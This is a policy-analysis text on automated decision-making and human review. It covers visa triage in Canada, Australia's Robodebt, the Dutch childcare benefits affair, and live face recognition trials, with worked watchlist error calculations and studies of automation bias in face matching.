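Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) applies the asymmetric rule to visas. It began sorting online visitor visa applications from China and India with statistical models in 2018 and added a model for all other countries in January 2022, according to *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, its briefing note for parliamentary questions.

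According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, the software sends complex applications to an officer for a full manual review. It approves eligibility automatically for routine applications, and an officer then does the security and criminal record checks and makes the final decision. The officer can overturn the automatic approval. One sign of a routine application is that Canada has approved the person for a visit in the past ten years, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022).

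Officers wrote some of the sorting rules, and machine learning produced others from past applications. The visitor visa model is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow. Peer reviewers from Canada's National Research Council suggested trying more complex models, but Das and colleagues report that IRCC kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

IRCC also tries to stop the software from influencing refusals. According to its impact assessment, officers see neither the sorting rules nor the system's analysis of the file. This is a sensible but incomplete precaution against automation bias, because an officer who gets a file with eligibility still undecided can infer that the software did not class it as routine. That inference should carry little weight. For applications to extend a visit, IRCC says that officers approve most of the files that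 the tool does not.

Some applications involve no officer. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists the electronic travel authorisation, a light check for travellers who do not need a visa, among the cases where software can approve eligibility and admissibility and make the final decision.

### Wrong approvals and long waits

The asymmetric rule makes sense where a wrong refusal does more damage than a wrong approval, or where someone will check again later. For example, a person with a Canadian visa still meets a border officer on arrival. A stadium has no second check, so other supporters bear the risk if its software wrongly clears a man whom a court has banned for violence. At a baggage scanner, a wrong clearance is more dangerous than a wrong stop, so letting the machine clear bags alone needs at least as much justification as letting it stop them.

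Checking a sample of automatic approvals helps only if mistakes are fairly common. When Immigration New Zealand (2022) prepared to automate work visa approvals, it planned random quality checks on 2 per cent of the work. If ten of 10,000 approvals were wrong, a 2 per cent sample would have only about an 18 per cent chance of including any of them.

Applicants the machine does not approve also have to wait for an officer. In the Reddit posts that Das and colleagues studied, one applicant reported that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. Another was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth, but IRCC had already refused them once. The researchers did not know which queue each applicant was in, so we cannot tell from the posts whether the sorting caused the delays. Automation may even shorten the manual queue by freeing officers' time, as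 IRCC intends, if the department does not then employ fewer of them.

IRCC's impact assessment rated the effect on applicants' rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software automates only approvals. That reasoning does not account for waiting times. A department that automates only approvals should publish processing times for each queue, because the overall average can improve while people in the manual queue wait longer than before.

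### Sorting as a decision

From 2015 the UK Home Office used a "streaming" tool that rated visa applications red, amber or green, with nationality among the factors. An officer decided every case, but officers gave red applications more scrutiny, spent longer on them and refused them more often.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with the legal campaign group Foxglove. They argued that it discriminated by nationality and that it was circular, because past refusals helped to put a nationality on the high-risk list and being on the list led to more refusals. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a judge ruled and without accepting the allegations. The circular effect can occur without bad faith, because officers who search one group of applications harder will find more reasons to refuse there, even if the groups are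 equally strong.

Rules that cover only decisions and recommendations can miss tools that influence officers in other ways. IRCC says that tools which neither make nor recommend a decision about a client do not need an impact assessment, although it has completed one for the sorting of overseas visitor visas. It also lists identifying applications "that may require additional verification" among its uses for automated systems. Such a flag does not recommend refusal, but it gives the officer a reason for doubt. In *Drawing the Line*, Bellissimo (2026), an immigration lawyer, writes that IRCC can no longer credibly describe its systems as mere internal tools.

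The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sorts some benefit requests in a similar way. Its Advances Model scores new requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and staff check for possible fraud in those that score above a threshold. An advance is meant to support someone until the first regular payment, so a long review can defeat its purpose even if the caseworker eventually approves it. The barristers' magazine Counsel reported in 2025 that the department's own analyses had found significant disparities in referrals and outcomes by age, reported illness, nationality and whether the claimant was in a couple. These disparities do not prove unfair treatment, because fraud rates may differ between groups. But the DWP trained the model on past fraud cases, which depend partly on whom its staff chose to investigate.

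A ranked list can also exclude people without anyone refusing them. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a humanitarian aid system that may rank households for human review but may not reject any. When the money runs out partway down such a list, every household below that point gets nothing.

A deployer can test whether its sorting influences officers by sending a random share of files to the other queue without telling them. If officers refuse similar applications more often when they arrive in the high-risk queue, the queue is affecting the decision.

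### Robodebt

In Australia, people on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, the government compared those reports with annual pay figures from the tax office. The scheme began with a pilot in 2015, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* dates the launch of the online version to July 2016. When the figures differed, the system asked the recipient to explain. If the recipient did not supply details, it spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt.

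Take a woman who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. Her income averaged A$500 a fortnight over the year, so the system treated her as having hidden A$500 in every fortnight she claimed benefits.

Staff had previously investigated such differences themselves and could ask employers for records. The acting Ombudsman's report, quoted in The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017), found that the online system shifted complex fact-finding from the department to the individual. Someone who misunderstood the letter, or had moved house and never received it, could end up with a debt that no official had examined. A benefit office following the EDPS's advice would have given the conflicting income records to a caseworker, but here they triggered an automatic process, and the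 recipient had to prove the result wrong.

Outside checks did not stop the scheme either. In 2017 the Ombudsman criticised its planning and usability but considered the system capable of calculating debts accurately (Computerworld, *Ombudsman*, 2017). The system could do so only if it had accurate fortnightly income data. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*), but the government continued to use it until November 2019.

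The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the responsible departments identify tribunal decisions with wider legal significance and bring them to senior officials. It also recommended better ways for frontline staff to report problems. Both recommendations address the fact that correcting one person's debt left the method in place for everyone else.

By then the scheme had raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, according to *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026). Repayments, cancelled debts and a further settlement in 2025 brought the total to A$2.4 billion.

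The Robodebt Royal Commission found that income averaging, as the government used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with social security law, so an official who averaged the same figures by hand would have raised the same unlawful debt. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop," but a reviewer could have prevented the harm only by obtaining evidence of fortnightly income and having the authority to drop the case when there was none.

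### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Human review did not prevent harm to tens of thousands of parents in the Netherlands. From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit, and staff manually checked those with the highest scores. One factor in the model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority found unlawful and discriminatory in July 2020.

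The staff were supposed to check a parent's documents before correcting or stopping the benefit. The software flagged applications and a person made any refusal, as the asymmetric rule requires. But Amnesty International found in 2021 that the staff received no explanation of why an application had scored high, so they knew a parent was under suspicion but not what to look for.

Even a well-informed reviewer would have had little room to help. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, the parliamentary committee that investigated the affair described an all-or-nothing approach in which a parent who could not prove that she had paid a small part of her childcare costs might have to repay the benefit for the whole year. In some fraud investigations, officials stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, without first assessing each one. The committee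 also blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts, which had upheld the harsh reading of the law for years. The government resigned in January 2021.

Many of these cases began with investigations of childcare agencies, so the scoring model caused only part of the harm. It exposed some parents more often to a rule that turned minor mistakes into ruinous debts. Under that rule, a conscientious caseworker could do great damage by correctly finding a missing receipt. Anyone planning a human check should therefore ask what the reviewer will have to do after finding a small error.

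Carney cites work by the Dutch legal scholar Maarten Bouwmeester on why legal safeguards fail in automated welfare systems. The reasons Bouwmeester gives include a lack of transparency, complicated rules and redress procedures, and too little legal aid. These are another reason not to rely on appeals to make up for a weak review, because the people a benefit office wrongly refuses are often the least able to appeal.

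### The case for automation

Officials working without software also make mistakes, and they are slower. A UK minister told Parliament in 2025 that the DWP's automated processes had handled 44.46 million claims and saved 3.4 million staff hours, according to Counsel, though the minister did not specify the period. The saving is less than five minutes per claim, but it adds up to a great deal of caseworkers' time. Automation can also get claimants with straightforward cases paid sooner.

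Software can also be more consistent than human officials. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared how often individual US officials granted asylum. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted it to 88 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 5 per cent. Differences between the cases are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. A fixed rule would at least have treated identical files alike, but that consistency has no value when the rule is wrong, as it was in Robodebt.

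A system's error rate should be compared with that of whatever the deployer would otherwise use. Togo's Novissi aid programme used mobile phone data to help choose poor households and, according to figures Nowak cites, missed 53 per cent of eligible households in rural areas. The government's other available option, choosing people by where they lived, would have missed between 55 and 67 per cent. A well-calibrated formula based on household characteristics would have missed about 37 per cent, but it needed a national register that Togo did not have.

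A benefit office considering automatic renewals should first measure how often its caseworkers wrongly refuse or delay them. If the software makes fewer mistakes on the same files, and passes every case it cannot approve to someone with the time and authority to decide it, having caseworkers decide routine renewals only makes claimants wait longer.

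## Setting the watchlist, the threshold and the number of alerts

A guard at a shop door judges only the people the system flags, after the deployer has chosen the watchlist and the match threshold. The watchlist, the threshold and the number of visitors largely determine how many innocent people come under suspicion each day, and a careful guard can only reduce that number.

### The share of alerts that are right

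The share of alerts that are correct depends on three quantities. Prevalence (p) is the share of visitors who are on the watchlist. The detection rate (d) is the share of listed visitors who trigger an alert, and the false alert rate (f) is the share of unlisted visitors who trigger one.

share of alerts that are right = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose 20,000 people visit a venue in a day and ten of them are on the watchlist. The system detects 90 per cent of those ten, which gives nine true alerts. It also raises a false alert for one in 1,000 of the other 19,990 visitors, or about 20 people. Only nine of the roughly 29 alerts, or 31 per cent, are correct. If the false alert rate were one in 10,000, there would be about two false alerts and 82 per cent of all alerts would be correct.

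| False alert rate | Detection rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share right | Wrongful refusals a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 9 | 200 | 4% | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 9 | 20 | 31% | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 9 | 2 | 82% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 7 | 2 | 78% | 0.5 |

The table's figures for wrongful refusals assume that reviewers stop three quarters of the false alerts, confirm every true one and turn away everyone whose alert they confirm. The three-quarters figure is a round number chosen for the calculation and isn't based on any measurement. At one false alert per 1,000 visitors, reviewers performing at that level would still turn away five innocent people a day, more than a third of everyone they refused. To reduce that to one every two days by better reviewing alone, they would have to stop 39 of every 40 false alerts.

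A stricter threshold usually lowers the detection rate too, so the table includes a row for a rate of 70 per cent. At that rate, the share of alerts that are correct falls only slightly, but three listed people enter unnoticed instead of one.

Prevalence matters just as much. On a day when only one listed person comes, about 4 per cent of the alerts are correct in a system with one false alert per 1,000 visitors, even though the software is the same. A provider can't promise a share of correct alerts without knowing who visits the site.

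The false alert rate also grows with every entry on the list. If one comparison in a million produces a false match, a list of 100 people causes about one false alert per 10,000 visitors, and a list of 1,000 causes about one per 1,000. Removing from the longer list 900 people who never come back would cut false alerts as much as setting a threshold that makes false matches ten times rarer, and it would not cause the system to miss anyone who does visit. This calculation assumes that every entry is equally likely to produce a false match, but one blurred picture may produce far more than its share.

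A deployer can also work backwards from the harm it will accept. If the venue will tolerate one wrongful refusal a month, and its reviewers stop three quarters of false alerts, it can allow four false alerts among the month's 600,000 visitors, or one in 150,000. It can then ask the provider which threshold achieves that rate with a list of its size, and how many listed people the system would miss at that threshold. If the system would miss too many, the venue can look for better pictures, accept more wrongful refusals or do without the system.

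### Reviewer minutes in the busiest hour

Visitors don't arrive evenly, so daily totals don't show the workload in the busiest hour. The staff time needed for comparison in that hour is the number of alerts multiplied by the number of reviewers who look at each one and by the minutes each reviewer spends on it.

If a fifth of the venue's visitors come in one hour, about six of the 29 alerts fall within it. Two reviewers who each spend two minutes on an alert need 24 reviewer-minutes. If they confirm three of the six and one reviewer talks to each person for ten minutes, the total is 54 of the 120 minutes available. The reviewers therefore have enough time overall, but alerts arrive at random, and at six an hour there is nearly a one in five chance that another comes in while they are still reviewing the last one.

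At a stadium, the whole crowd may arrive within an hour. Comparing all 29 alerts at four minutes each would take 116 reviewer-minutes, which leaves two reviewers almost no time to speak to anyone. With one false alert per 10,000 visitors, they would have 11 alerts to compare, which would take 44 minutes. A deployer who neither raises the threshold nor adds staff effectively cuts the time reviewers have for each alert.

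Old alerts are also a hazard. At Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain whose staff have removed innocent shoppers, an alert can stay on staff devices for up to an hour, according to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Failure*. Staff who see an alert late have to work out which of the people now in the shop triggered it.

### The Foodstuffs North Island trial

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket group, ran live face recognition in 25 stores from 8 February to 7 September 2024, while the country's privacy regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, held an inquiry. The Office counted 225,972,004 scans, including repeated scans of the same person, and 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 (69 per cent) were confirmed matches. Two trained staff members had to verify each match, according to RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's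 use is justified* (2025).

Some of the other 534 alerts may have been correct, because staff may have lost sight of people before they could check them. If all 534 were false, the software would have made one false alert in about 420,000 scans, but nearly a third of its alerts would have been wrong.

Scarlatti, an analytics firm that evaluated the trial, found nine cases in which staff approached the wrong person. In two of them, staff asked the shopper to leave, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024). Staff banned one misidentified shopper, a Māori woman in Rotorua, from the store although she showed identification. If they looked at it and still trusted the alert, they showed the strong form of automation bias.

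Overload is unlikely to explain these mistakes, since each store had only about 70 alerts in the whole trial, or one every three days. Staff were more likely to be short of practice.

Scarlatti was too narrow in attributing all nine errors to a failure in the human process, because retraining staff would not have removed a bad picture from the watchlist. *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, Mary Sagen's guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, quotes the regulator's finding that the company should have checked for low-quality watchlist pictures before the trial began. The regulator counted this failure among four factors in a serious misidentification.

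After two misidentifications that harmed shoppers, Foodstuffs raised the match threshold from 90 to 92.5 per cent. It also changed the rules on picture quality, alert checks and staff training, and no further harmful incidents followed, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand’s privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*. Because there were only two incidents to begin with and Foodstuffs made several changes at once, nobody can tell whether the higher threshold, the other changes or chance explains the lack of further incidents.

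The threshold is now 93 per cent, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026). The company calls this an "accuracy level", which is easily misread as the share of alerts that are correct. In the trial, every alert scored at least 90 per cent, but staff confirmed only 69 per cent of them.

### What the critics recalculated

Foodstuffs first announced 1,747 alerts, with one misidentification and four cases in which staff established the customer's identity after speaking to them. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* argues that those four were also misidentifications. It adds that staff approached only about half of the people who set off alerts, so nobody knew how many of the other alerts were wrong. It counted five errors in about 875 approaches, or one in 175, while the company's count implied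 about one in 1,750. Using the later total of nine errors, the rate is roughly one in 97 approaches.

Sagen went further and counted 117 potential failures. She quotes the inquiry report as estimating up to 13 cases in which the check failed, because fewer than two staff had verified the match or because staff later found they had the wrong person. She adds 104 cases in which the stores' notes were too poor to establish what had happened. The total is best read as an upper limit, since an incomplete note is not evidence that staff stopped the wrong person.

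| What is counted as an error | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 wrong approaches | 225,972,004 scans | 1 in 25 million |
| 9 wrong approaches | 1,742 alerts | 1 in 194 |
| 9 wrong approaches | about 870 approaches | 1 in 97 |
| Up to 117 failed or unclear checks | 1,736 alerts (Sagen's total) | 1 in 15 |

The staff who were supposed to catch wrong alerts also decided which alerts counted as right, so the 1,208 confirmed matches may include errors that neither recalculation removes. If two employees wrongly agreed on a match and the shopper left without protest, the match still counted as confirmed. Staff discovered wrong matches mainly when they spoke to the person and found out who it was.

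Neither the regulator's summary nor the company's account of the evaluation mentions anyone outside the stores comparing the pictures again. Scarlatti worked for Foodstuffs, and its published findings cover harm and wrong approaches. The regulator's staff visited ten stores, but Sagen writes that Foodstuffs supervised their interviews there. An outside check would be difficult under the company's 2026 rules, because the system deletes the picture behind each alert at midnight and the record it emails to head office for auditing contains no image. Deletion protects shoppers' privacy, but an auditor who reads that two people agreed cannot check whether they were right. Keeping the pictures from a small random sample of alerts for a few weeks, under restricted access, would be a reasonable compromise.

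Scarlatti estimated that face recognition reduced serious harmful behaviour in Foodstuffs' trial stores by 16 per cent, or about 100 events, and concluded that this benefit outweighed the wrong approaches. The regulator found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act and was effective, but advised treating the results with some caution. The estimate is less certain than the count of alerts because the comparison stores stopped reporting regularly, so the evaluation had to rely more on changes over time.

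### Errors per scan and errors per alert

Police in Western Australia used live face recognition at 100 deployments between 22 June and 31 October 2026, with cameras on or near a marked vehicle. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports final figures of 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts and nine incorrect alerts. The force gives the error rate as 0.00065 per cent of faces scanned and takes this as a sign of high accuracy. As a share of alerts, the error rate is 3.1 per cent, or about one in 32.

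The interim figures also had a much lower error rate per scan than per alert. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece, cites eight incorrect alerts out of 209, after more than 905,000 scans. The incorrect alerts were 0.0009 per cent of scans and 3.8 per cent of alerts.

Both percentages are correct. The rate per scan helps passers-by judge the risk of walking past the van, although that risk is higher if the cameras scan them several times. An officer looking at an alert needs the rate per alert. Neither percentage accounts for people on the watchlist who walked past undetected, so a system that never raised an alert would have a perfect rate per scan.

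Measuring errors per scan also makes a shop's error rate look low. The Foodstuffs cameras made more than 42,000 scans a day in each store, which is probably several times the number of customers. The error rate per visitor would be higher by the same factor.

The Western Australian result is still good. The police had one incorrect alert in about 153,000 scans, close to the rate the venue in the example needed, with an alert list of more than 4,000 people, according to The Greek Herald's *Zempilas backs WA facial recognition trial*. However, these are the police's own figures, published before they had finished evaluating the trial.

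IBTimes UK reports a claim of 99.98 per cent accuracy for Facewatch, a company that supplies face recognition to British shops, but does not say how the figure was measured or what it is a percentage of. In an earlier statement, Facewatch (2023) put its accuracy "in live conditions" at 99.87 per cent.

If 99.98 per cent is the share of visitors whom the system classifies correctly, the remaining 0.02 per cent could mean four false alerts among the venue's 20,000 daily visitors. With nine true alerts, almost a third of the day's alerts would be wrong. If 99.98 per cent is instead the share of alerts that are correct, only one alert in 5,000 is wrong, and a shop with one alert a day could expect to go more than 13 years before its first mistake. A shop considering the system should ask Facewatch which it means. Either figure would probably exclude cases in which the software was right but staff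 approached the wrong person, which is how Facewatch and Sainsbury's explained one recent removal.

### Differences between demographic groups

An average false alert rate can hide large differences between groups. When the Foodstuffs trial began, New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner warned that global evaluations of even the most accurate software show more false matches for people of colour, especially women of colour (Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Privacy Commissioner to keep a close eye on Foodstuffs North Island*). But Facewatch wrote in 2023 that modern training data had "pretty much eliminated" racial bias.

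The size of the difference depends on the product. In ongoing tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), performance varies with the algorithm, the test conditions and the demographic group, so a deployer has to look up its own provider's software and can't rely on a figure for face recognition in general. Even then, the result may not hold at a shop door. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* points out that NIST's test pictures include mugshots and service-desk webcam images, which are easier to match than those from many real cameras.

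A modest difference in rates is enough to concentrate false alerts on a minority. Suppose a fifth of the venue's 20,000 daily visitors belong to a group with a false alert rate of one in 2,000, while the rate for everyone else is one in 10,000. The 4,000 people in that group would receive about two false alerts a day, and the other 16,000 visitors would receive about 1.6. The overall rate of about one in 5,500 would not show this difference.

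The watchlist can produce a similar effect even when the software has no fault. A false match occurs when a passer-by resembles someone on the list, so if most entries are young men from one ethnic group, other young men from that group are the most likely to set off a false alert. In the London police's count, eight of ten false alerts concerned Black people. That count cannot by itself establish how far the algorithm was to blame, because ten is a small number and interpreting it also requires knowing who was on the list and who walked past the cameras.

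Foodstuffs did not record the ethnicity of the people its staff misidentified, citing privacy. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori data ethicist, told Consumer NZ that asking shoppers their ethnicity would offend them, but thought staff could have noted what they saw. The regulator now expects the company to monitor how skin tone affects both accuracy and stores' responses.

Deployers can't assume that someone else has already checked a system for bias. In December 2025 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office complained that it had only just learned of "historical bias" in the algorithm police use to search stored images in a national database, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police (ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025)). A shop has less influence over its provider than a national regulator has over a ministry, so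 before signing a contract it should demand results for each demographic group at the threshold it will use.

New Zealand's regulator relies on human checks to deal with the remaining bias. Reviewers can reject wrong matches for people in any group, but only after the system has singled out more people from one group, and they will miss some wrong matches. It is safer to set the threshold so that the false alert rate is acceptable for the group with the highest rate.

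### Who may be on the list, and on what proof

The formula for correct alerts doesn't account for errors in the watchlist. If one in ten entries names someone who did nothing wrong, about one of the venue's nine true alerts a day will lead to a wrongful refusal. At one false alert per 10,000 visitors, that is more wrongful refusals than false matches cause after review. Reviewers can't catch these errors by comparing faces, because the faces match.

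Foodstuffs' 2026 rules are unusually detailed. Staff may list as an "offender" anyone who has assaulted, threatened or abused someone, damaged goods or property, stolen or tried to steal high-value items, or returned in breach of a ban for such behaviour. They may also list an accomplice who actively helped, but not anyone under 18 or anyone they class as vulnerable. Before adding a person, two authorised employees must confirm that the criteria apply and take reasonable steps to ensure the picture is good.

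The standard of proof for a watchlist entry is a reasonable belief based on supporting evidence, such as camera footage, and no conviction is required. Requiring one would leave most lists nearly empty, and Foodstuffs says that the police do not attend thefts worth less than NZ$1,000. But store staff can be mistaken about a stranger, so the evidence needs to be kept with the entry for as long as the entry exists. Otherwise, if the person later objects, employees have nothing to check the objection against.

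Offenders stay on the list for up to two years and accomplices for three months. Keeping entries longer also causes more false alerts for people who aren't on the list. A store that adds ten people a month will have about 240 entries if it keeps each for two years and 30 if it keeps each for three months, so by the earlier arithmetic the longer period causes eight times as many false alerts. Sharing lists between stores has the same effect. Foodstuffs confines each list to one store. If 25 stores pooled equally long lists, each would compare its customers with 25 times as many faces, most of them belonging to people who shop elsewhere.

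Police watchlists mix people who require very different responses. Western Australia's watchlist included suspects, people with outstanding warrants, people under legal restrictions, missing persons and people at risk. A reviewer needs to see which category applies, because a missing person needs a welfare check, while someone with a warrant may need to be arrested.

Rules on who can be added to a watchlist also fail if staff can go around them. In September 2026 the ICO reprimanded the Metropolitan Police because officers had used a retail-crime platform that the force had not approved. Between January and September 2024 they uploaded information on 179 people, three of them under 18, while trying to identify suspected shoplifters. The regulator's account does not mention face matching, but staff could easily add names to a watchlist in the same way.

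### Who corrects the list

Foodstuffs reviews its watchlist entries every quarter and deletes any with evidence of inaccuracy, bias or incorrect process. It also considers removing entries that cause excessive false alerts. A person on the list can ask for removal by email, stating the store, the date and time of the incident, what happened and why the entry should be removed.

That route suits someone who was involved in an incident and disputes the store's version. It does little for a shopper who only resembles an offender, since she has no entry to remove and can't describe an incident she knows nothing about. She depends on an employee to report the false alert and a manager to replace or delete the picture.

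The UK Home Office left border officers without any such procedure for more than a year. On 2 October 2024 it introduced Helios, a system that lets officers search watchlist information held in several databases. Under the old system, a dedicated team had corrected mistakes in real time. Helios users could not amend records and had to report errors to whoever owned the original data. ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* reports that the department set up no dedicated way to do this. The department also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record that needed correcting.

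In the first ten days staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the relevant records. Other staff may not have reported errors, because they did not know how. The Home Office introduced a temporary online form on 25 October 2025. By March 2026 officers had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the department had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. In 2026 the regulator reprimanded the Home Office for breaking the legal requirement to keep personal data accurate.

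The regulator's account does not mention face matching here either, but the failure would be the same with faces. Those 5,000 removals suggest that many of the officers' reports were correct. The department had given officers no way to fix the errors they found, so the same record could stop a traveller again on the next trip.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Home Office Reprimanded After GDPR Failure at the Border* reports that no affected traveller had complained to the Home Office, possibly because it never told them why officers had stopped them. A deployer that waits for complaints before correcting its list will therefore miss many errors. Reviewers should be able to report a doubtful entry from the alert screen to a named person who can suspend it the same day. The report should include enough detail to find the record.

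## Estimating how many wrong face matches a reviewer will catch

The calculations for the venue with 20,000 visitors a day assumed that reviewers stop three quarters of false alerts. Psychologists have tested how often people catch such errors, usually by showing them two photographs and a machine's verdict and asking whether both photographs show the same person. Their results suggest that three quarters is optimistic.

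### Skill without a machine

A reviewer at a gate nearly always compares pictures of strangers, which is harder than matching two pictures of a friend. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, put the usual error rate for unfamiliar faces at 10 to 20 per cent with good pictures taken under favourable conditions. Error rates above 30 per cent are common when the pictures vary as much as they do in practice.

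People who match faces for a living are often no better at it than untrained people. According to Carragher and Hancock, White and colleagues tested passport officers in 2014 and found that they were as accurate, on average, as untrained participants. Individual officers scored from 57 to 95 per cent, so an office's chance of catching an impostor would have depended heavily on who was on duty.

A 2017 study by Wirth and Carbon found instead that German passport officers outperformed novices, although those who had served longest tended to do worse. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, suggest that initial training may explain the officers' advantage. They also say that professional facial examiners and "super-recognisers", who have an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, reliably excel.

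A deployer will therefore probably gain more by testing job applicants on face matching than by hiring for experience. Asking applicants how good they are is a poor substitute, because in Mueller and colleagues' research, people's estimates of their own accuracy were only weakly related to their scores.

### The effect of a wrong verdict

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human-computer interaction in face matching*, imitated the screen of an officer who supervises passport gates. In each of three experiments, 30 students judged 210 pairs of photographs, 15 of which showed two different people. Each pair had a coloured label reading "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, the labels were right for 60 per cent of the pairs, wrong for 20 per cent and "unresolved" for the rest. Fysh and Bindemann told one group to ignore the labels and another to check each pair carefully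 because some labels were wrong.

| Instruction | What the pair showed | Correct answers with a right label | With "unresolved" | With a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | One person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Two people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check the labels | One person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check the labels | Two people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The last row matters most at a shop door, where every alert amounts to a "same" label and a false alert to a wrong "same" label. Students who were checking the labels caught 69 per cent of the different-person pairs shown without a label, but only 48 per cent of those wrongly labelled "same". A correct "different" label raised the 69 per cent figure by only one point.

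A passport gate that rejects a rightful holder has in effect put a wrong "different" label on a same-person pair. Students checking the labels accepted 66 per cent of such pairs as the same person. In the earlier example, about 200 rightful holders a day are sent to the officers' desk. If the officers performed like these students and had only the two faces to go on, they would doubt about 68 of them.

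Telling students to ignore the labels weakened the effect, but their accuracy was still eight or nine percentage points lower with wrong labels than with right ones.

In the third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann let a new group of students learn to trust the labels. No label was wrong for the first 140 pairs, and for the first 70 students also saw whether each of their answers was correct. Some labels in the last 70 pairs were wrong, and accuracy on different-person pairs was 39 points lower with a wrong label than with a right one. An officer whose gates have worked well all morning has similar reasons to trust them.

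These figures come from few observations. Each student who checked the labels saw only three different-person pairs with a wrong "same" label, so the 48 per cent is based on 90 judgments. Sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 38 and 58 per cent. The 39-point drop is even less certain, because each student saw only one such pair.

### Ability and readiness to say "same"

A wrong label might distract people from the faces, so that they notice fewer differences, or it might make them more willing to answer "same" despite the differences they do notice. Researchers can measure these two effects separately using signal detection theory. It assumes that each pair of faces gives the observer an impression of similarity, and that the observer answers "same" when that impression is stronger than an internal cut-off.

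Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the observer's impressions separate same-person pairs from different-person pairs. The criterion (c) is the position of the cut-off. As with the match threshold in the software, a higher criterion means the observer needs more resemblance before answering "same".

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

H is the share of same-person pairs that the observer calls "same", and F is the share of different-person pairs that the observer calls "same". The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50 per cent at zero.

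Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, used this method with 376 paid volunteers in Maryland. They analysed the answers of 343, after excluding those who failed on pictures of celebrities. The volunteers worked on paper and judged 12 difficult pairs of faces, half of which showed two different people. All but one group also saw a verdict of "same" or "different" with each pair. The verdicts were right half the time, and the researchers said that either a computer or a person had made them.

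| Verdict shown | Same-person pairs called "same" (H) | Different-person pairs called "same" (F) | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

For pairs with a "same" verdict, z(H) is about 0.58 and z(F) about −0.67, so the criterion is about 0.05. A "different" verdict raised the criterion to 0.27, so volunteers wanted more resemblance before answering "same". The confidence intervals for the criterion under the two verdicts did not overlap. Sensitivity changed less, and the evidence for that change is weaker because its intervals overlapped. Howard and colleagues concluded that the verdicts had biased the volunteers' decisions without reducing their ability to tell the faces apart, but overlapping intervals can't rule out a small loss of ability.

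The verdicts had the same effect whether they supposedly came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers distrusted other people's identifications (18 per cent) than a computer's (8 per cent). A guard who hears a colleague say "that's him" may therefore be swayed as much as one who reads a computer's verdict.

Warning reviewers to be stricter can move their criterion, but it doesn't improve their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell two strangers apart. If a venue's reviewers were strict enough to catch 90 per cent of wrong matches, the formulas imply that, at a sensitivity of 1.39, they would accept only about 54 per cent of the right ones. Nearly half of the barred people whom the system detected would then get in. Catching more wrong matches without rejecting more right ones requires better pictures, more able reviewers or evidence other than the face.

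### Reviewer and machine against machine alone

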